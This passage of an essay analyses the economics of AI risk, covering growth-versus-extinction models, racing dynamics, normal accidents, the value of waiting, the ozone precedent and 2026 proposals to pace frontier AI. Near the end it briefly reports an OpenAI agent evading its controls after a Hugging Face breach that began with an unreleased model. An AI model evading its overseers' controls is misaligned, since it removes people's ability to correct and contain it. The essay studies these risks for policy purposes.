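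If the danger never passes, catastrophe will eventually come however fast technology develops, but the speed of development can affect when. A civilisation that could hold the annual hazard rate at 0.1% would expect to last another 1,000 years. If further progress permanently raised the rate to 1%, it would expect to last only 100. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life like this. Their argument for faster development therefore depends on the danger being temporary and on governments responding to it at least tolerably well.

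### How much risk growth is worth

Other economists ask how much risk people should accept in return for growth. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, considers an AI that makes the economy grow much faster but might kill everyone. In his simplest example, while people use the AI, consumption grows by 10% a year and the risk of extinction is 1% a year. They can stop using it at any time and keep the gains.

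People should stop using the AI when another year of growth is no longer worth another year of risk. With these figures, they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Suppose the ratio starts at six. If risk aversion is 1, the ratio rises by 0.1 a year, so people use the AI for 40 years. Over that time they run a one-in-three risk of extinction and, if they survive, become 55 times richer. If risk aversion is 2, they stop after about four and a half years, having run a 4% risk of extinction.

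People would accept more risk if AI also cured diseases. Someone who could expect 40 more years of life, or 80 with AI, might accept an immediate risk of death of up to 50% if she cared only about her own life expectancy. The calculation is very different if she also cares about people who have not been born.

An online extension of this model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, examines whether people should pause before they use such an AI. A correction in August 2025 reported that the original code contained an error and that, with the error fixed, a pause is best in some cases.

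In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) compare a world that keeps growing at 1.75% a year with one that hands control to AI and grows much faster. The table uses an assumed growth rate of 30% a year under AI and an assumed discount rate of 3% a year.

| Risk aversion | Largest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
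| 1 | 45% | After 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | After 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | After 379 years |

The acceptable risk of immediate extinction falls by a factor of about 40,000 as risk aversion rises from 1 to 2. With risk aversion above 1, there is a limit to how good life can become, so even enormous wealth cannot compensate for a substantial risk of losing everything. Growiec and Prettner think values above 1 fit the evidence better and conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. They also warn that a few company heads and politicians may make the decision, and that these people may be much less risk-averse than the public.

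The evidence on risk aversion mostly comes from choices about money and work. Nobody knows whether it also describes how people feel, or ought to feel, about the end of humanity. The models still show that two people who agree about the danger and the benefits could reasonably disagree about whether to go ahead.

### Racing

In these models a single planner chooses for everyone, but real developers have rivals. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed how rivalry can make haste dangerous. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of safety.

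The outcome depends on "enmity", e, which measures how much each team would hate to see another win. It ranges from 0, where a team considers a rival's safe victory as good as its own, to 1, where it considers that victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by an amount d. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win by choosing slightly less than s − d. That would be worth about s − d to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The rival holds back only if

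s − d ≤ s × (1 − e), which means s ≤ d/e.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most d/e, its lead divided by the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80% if enmity is 1 and 60% if it is 0.5. If enmity is 0.2, the leader can be completely safe.

More teams make the race more dangerous because they shrink the leader's lead. If skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that danger rises when teams know more about each other's progress, since a team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety.

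The model leaves out much that could restrain a race. In it, there is only one prize, no government punishes carelessness, and the teams never learn from smaller accidents. It also assumes that safety always slows a team down, although a company whose products keep failing may lose customers to a more careful one. But the model does explain why a developer might take a risk that it thinks is too high, and why its promise to be careful is unreliable if its lead is small.

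### Accidents that nobody designed

Haste could cause accidents even without a race. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose many parts affect each other in unexpected ways and where failures spread too quickly for anyone to step in.

Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed. Other instruments seemed to show that the reactor held too much water, so the operators reduced the emergency cooling it needed. Each fault was minor, and nobody had foreseen the combination. Perrow warned that extra safety devices can make matters worse because they add parts that can interact.

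Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more hopeful. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants that had very few serious accidents despite being complex. The staff trained constantly, checked each other's work, and could stop an operation if they saw something wrong. Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many near misses and concluded that they fitted Perrow's theory better.

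Perrow's theory is hard to test because researchers haven't agreed on how to measure complexity. It also doesn't predict which accidents will happen, so it makes catastrophe foreseeable only in the sense that something will eventually go wrong. The two schools largely agree about speed, though. The organisations that impressed the Berkeley researchers had refined their routines over years of practice with equipment that changed slowly.

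A system with 20 parts has 190 pairs of parts that could interact, and one with 40 parts has 780. If engineers double the number of parts from 20 to 40 and halve the total testing time, the time available to test each pair falls to about an eighth of what it was.

### The value of waiting

Waiting is useful if people learn something before they take a step they cannot reverse. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used the example of developing a wilderness to show that someone who expects to learn more should be more reluctant to make an irreversible change, even if she is not averse to risk.

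Suppose a new technology has an 80% chance of being safe, in which case it brings a benefit of 10, and a 20% chance of causing a permanent loss of 30. Using it now has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, which is better than never using it. Now suppose researchers will know in a few years whether it is safe, and the delay would reduce the benefit to 9. People who wait can use the technology only if it is safe, for an expected value of 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, which is 5.2 more than using it now.

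The advantage of delay disappears if nobody learns anything in the meantime. This may be true of some dangers of AI, because researchers can study a powerful system properly only once it exists. Delay can also do permanent harm, since patients may die before a cure arrives.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman applied this reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, companies in many industries can adopt a new technology that might turn out to be harmful, and society gradually learns whether it is. The best policy is to adopt it slowly at first, then faster if no disaster has occurred. If the harm would grow with the technology's power, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because more will be at stake if it proves harmful and people can still enjoy the improvements later. Without regulation, companies adopt it too quickly because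 other people bear part of the harm.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model differs from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's mainly in how it treats delay, which is why their conclusions seem to conflict. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat a year of delay as another year of exposure to danger, while Acemoglu and Lensman treat it as another year of evidence. A pause is therefore most valuable when the existing danger is low and researchers have a definite question they can answer during it.

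### Ozone: a mistake the world had time to correct

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) spread widely and damaged the whole planet, but people still had time to correct the problem. Chemists developed them in the late 1920s as safe gases for refrigerators, and manufacturers later put them in spray cans. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone above Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later.

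Countries have since phased out about 99% of the substances the treaty controls. According to a United Nations assessment published in January 2023, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. The recovery is slow because some CFCs stay in the air for about a century. In a 2009 NASA simulation of a world without the treaty, two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065.

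The damage was reversible because it depended on continued emissions. CFCs do not reproduce, as mirror bacteria would, or resist attempts to remove them. A few large companies made most of them and could sell substitutes instead. Partly by luck, the damage also became visible long before it threatened survival. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone much more effectively than chlorine. If industry had used bromine compounds instead, the hole might have covered the whole world by the 1970s, before anyone knew how to look for it.

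Thirteen years passed between the first warning that CFCs could damage the ozone layer and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limited them. In that time, an activity that grows by 3% a year becomes about one and a half times as large, while one that doubles every year becomes more than 8,000 times as large. A response that was fast enough for CFCs could therefore be far too late for a technology that doubles every year, even if people reacted just as sensibly.

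### Whether safety work only makes the fall longer

Caution might also make an accident worse by delaying it. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet above the ground when she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only help her climb higher before she fell, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break an ankle.

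They argue that AI safety work may resemble the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

1. A serious failure of AI will happen sooner or later.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety work delays the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do something that they expect to make matters worse.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety will improve fast enough to prevent the failure altogether, because it always depends on fallible people and devices. Safety also becomes harder to improve as it approaches perfection, while causing damage takes no precision. Even if AI improved safety as much as it increased the danger, a brief period in which the danger was ahead could be enough for a catastrophe.

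The first premise is too strong. Failure is certain only if the risks over time add up to infinity, and safety that improves fast enough can keep the total finite without ever being perfect. The second premise also has a limit. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that above a certain height every fall kills the climber, so climbing higher no longer makes a fall worse.

The argument is also weak because it covers only the first failure. A small fall helps the climber if she then gives up, but not if she starts again the next morning. Suppose that without safety work, AI is sure to fail early, with a 5% chance that the harm is permanent. With safety work, there is a 30% chance that it fails later, and a 40% chance that the harm from that failure is permanent. If we count only the first failure, the risk of permanent harm is 5% without safety work and 12% with it, so the argument seems to succeed.

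But people who survive the early failure might carry on and have the later one too. If there is a 50% chance of that, the risk without safety work is 5% + 95% × 50% × 40%, or 24%. In this example, withholding safety work is better only if the early failure has at least an 82% chance of making people stop or solve the problem. AI companies' behaviour in 2026 gives little reason to expect that. OpenAI missed signs of trouble for two months before the Hugging Face breach, and another of its agents evaded its controls two months afterwards.

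The argument is more convincing about safety work that mainly lets a company release a more powerful product. Measures that limit the damage from a failure are harder to criticise, because they help however powerful the technology is, provided that they do not encourage companies to build something more powerful.

### The dispute over pacing AI

In the summer of 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. He called the comparison imperfect because the companies had made no formal agreement. He also described two plans that might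 have a similar effect. The White House wanted to vet the most advanced models before release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an industry body to test them.

In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the speed of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need for pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators.

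Others thought companies could manage the risk themselves. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down and cited Meta's decision to delay one of its own models over safety, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat. In the race model, a company can delay like this without being overtaken only if its lead is large enough. Leading AI companies are often only a few months apart, so a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one.

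President Trump also rejected the idea, saying that the United States was not going to put on the brakes. A common reason for this view is the fear that China would take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this fear is exaggerated. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. They train on the output of American models, copy methods already proved by others, and sometimes obtain secrets. If American companies advanced more slowly, Chinese ones would have less to copy.

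ChinaTalk considers two policies. Limits on computing power, or on the use of AI to do AI research, would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Each improvement requires several times as much computing power as the last, so a company that loses some of it falls behind less than one might expect. If frontier models needed five times as much computing power every year, a company that gave up half of its computing power would fall about five months behind. Longer safety tests before release would probably shrink the lead even less, since Chinese companies would also have to wait for the new models. But such tests would not slow the development of AI inside the companies, so they would not prevent accidents there. The Hugging Face breach, for example, began with an unreleased model.

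These estimates are based on how much Chinese developers have relied on American work in the past. They might learn to manage without it, especially if a slowdown gave them a reason to. A lead of six or seven months also leaves little time for caution if nobody knows how long the necessary safety research will take.

In November the calls for a slowdown grew more urgent. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key to coordinating an AI slowdown*, reported METR's estimate that the pace of AI research at Anthropic had doubled by October, mainly because AI was doing more of the work. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. If the pace has doubled, a two-month safety review now has to cover what used to be four months of progress. The same week, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann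 hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Many researchers took this as a sign that AI might soon be able to build its own successors.

Anthropic did not let METR assess how it divides its computing power between making AI more capable and making it safer. Knowing the split would help show whether safety is keeping up, which separates Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reassuring case from their disastrous one. Kahn writes that AI safety experts widely criticised the restriction.

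Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, then suggested a way to coordinate a slowdown. Companies would measure their models by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with lower scores meaning better predictions. They would agree not to go below a certain score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. According to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), OpenAI published scores of 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its newest models. Perplexity as usually defined cannot fall below 1, the score of a perfect predictor, so these figures must use some other scale.

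The measure has stayed informative while many tests of particular skills have become too easy. But giving a model more time to reason can make it more capable without changing its perplexity. Pachocki did not name a first threshold, and the companies would need a way to check each other's figures. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has called on other companies to publish their scores. Publishing them without agreeing on a limit might do harm, if Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman are right that rivals take more risks when they can see how close the race is.

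The companies meanwhile kept releasing new models. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* lists three November releases, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Neon. His *AI #197* reports that by early December OpenAI had agreed to admit some form of embedded evaluators, and Amodei had published a second essay listing five things AI legislation should include. With a law in place, a careful company would no longer have to rely on its rivals' promises, though each country could still worry about companies abroad.
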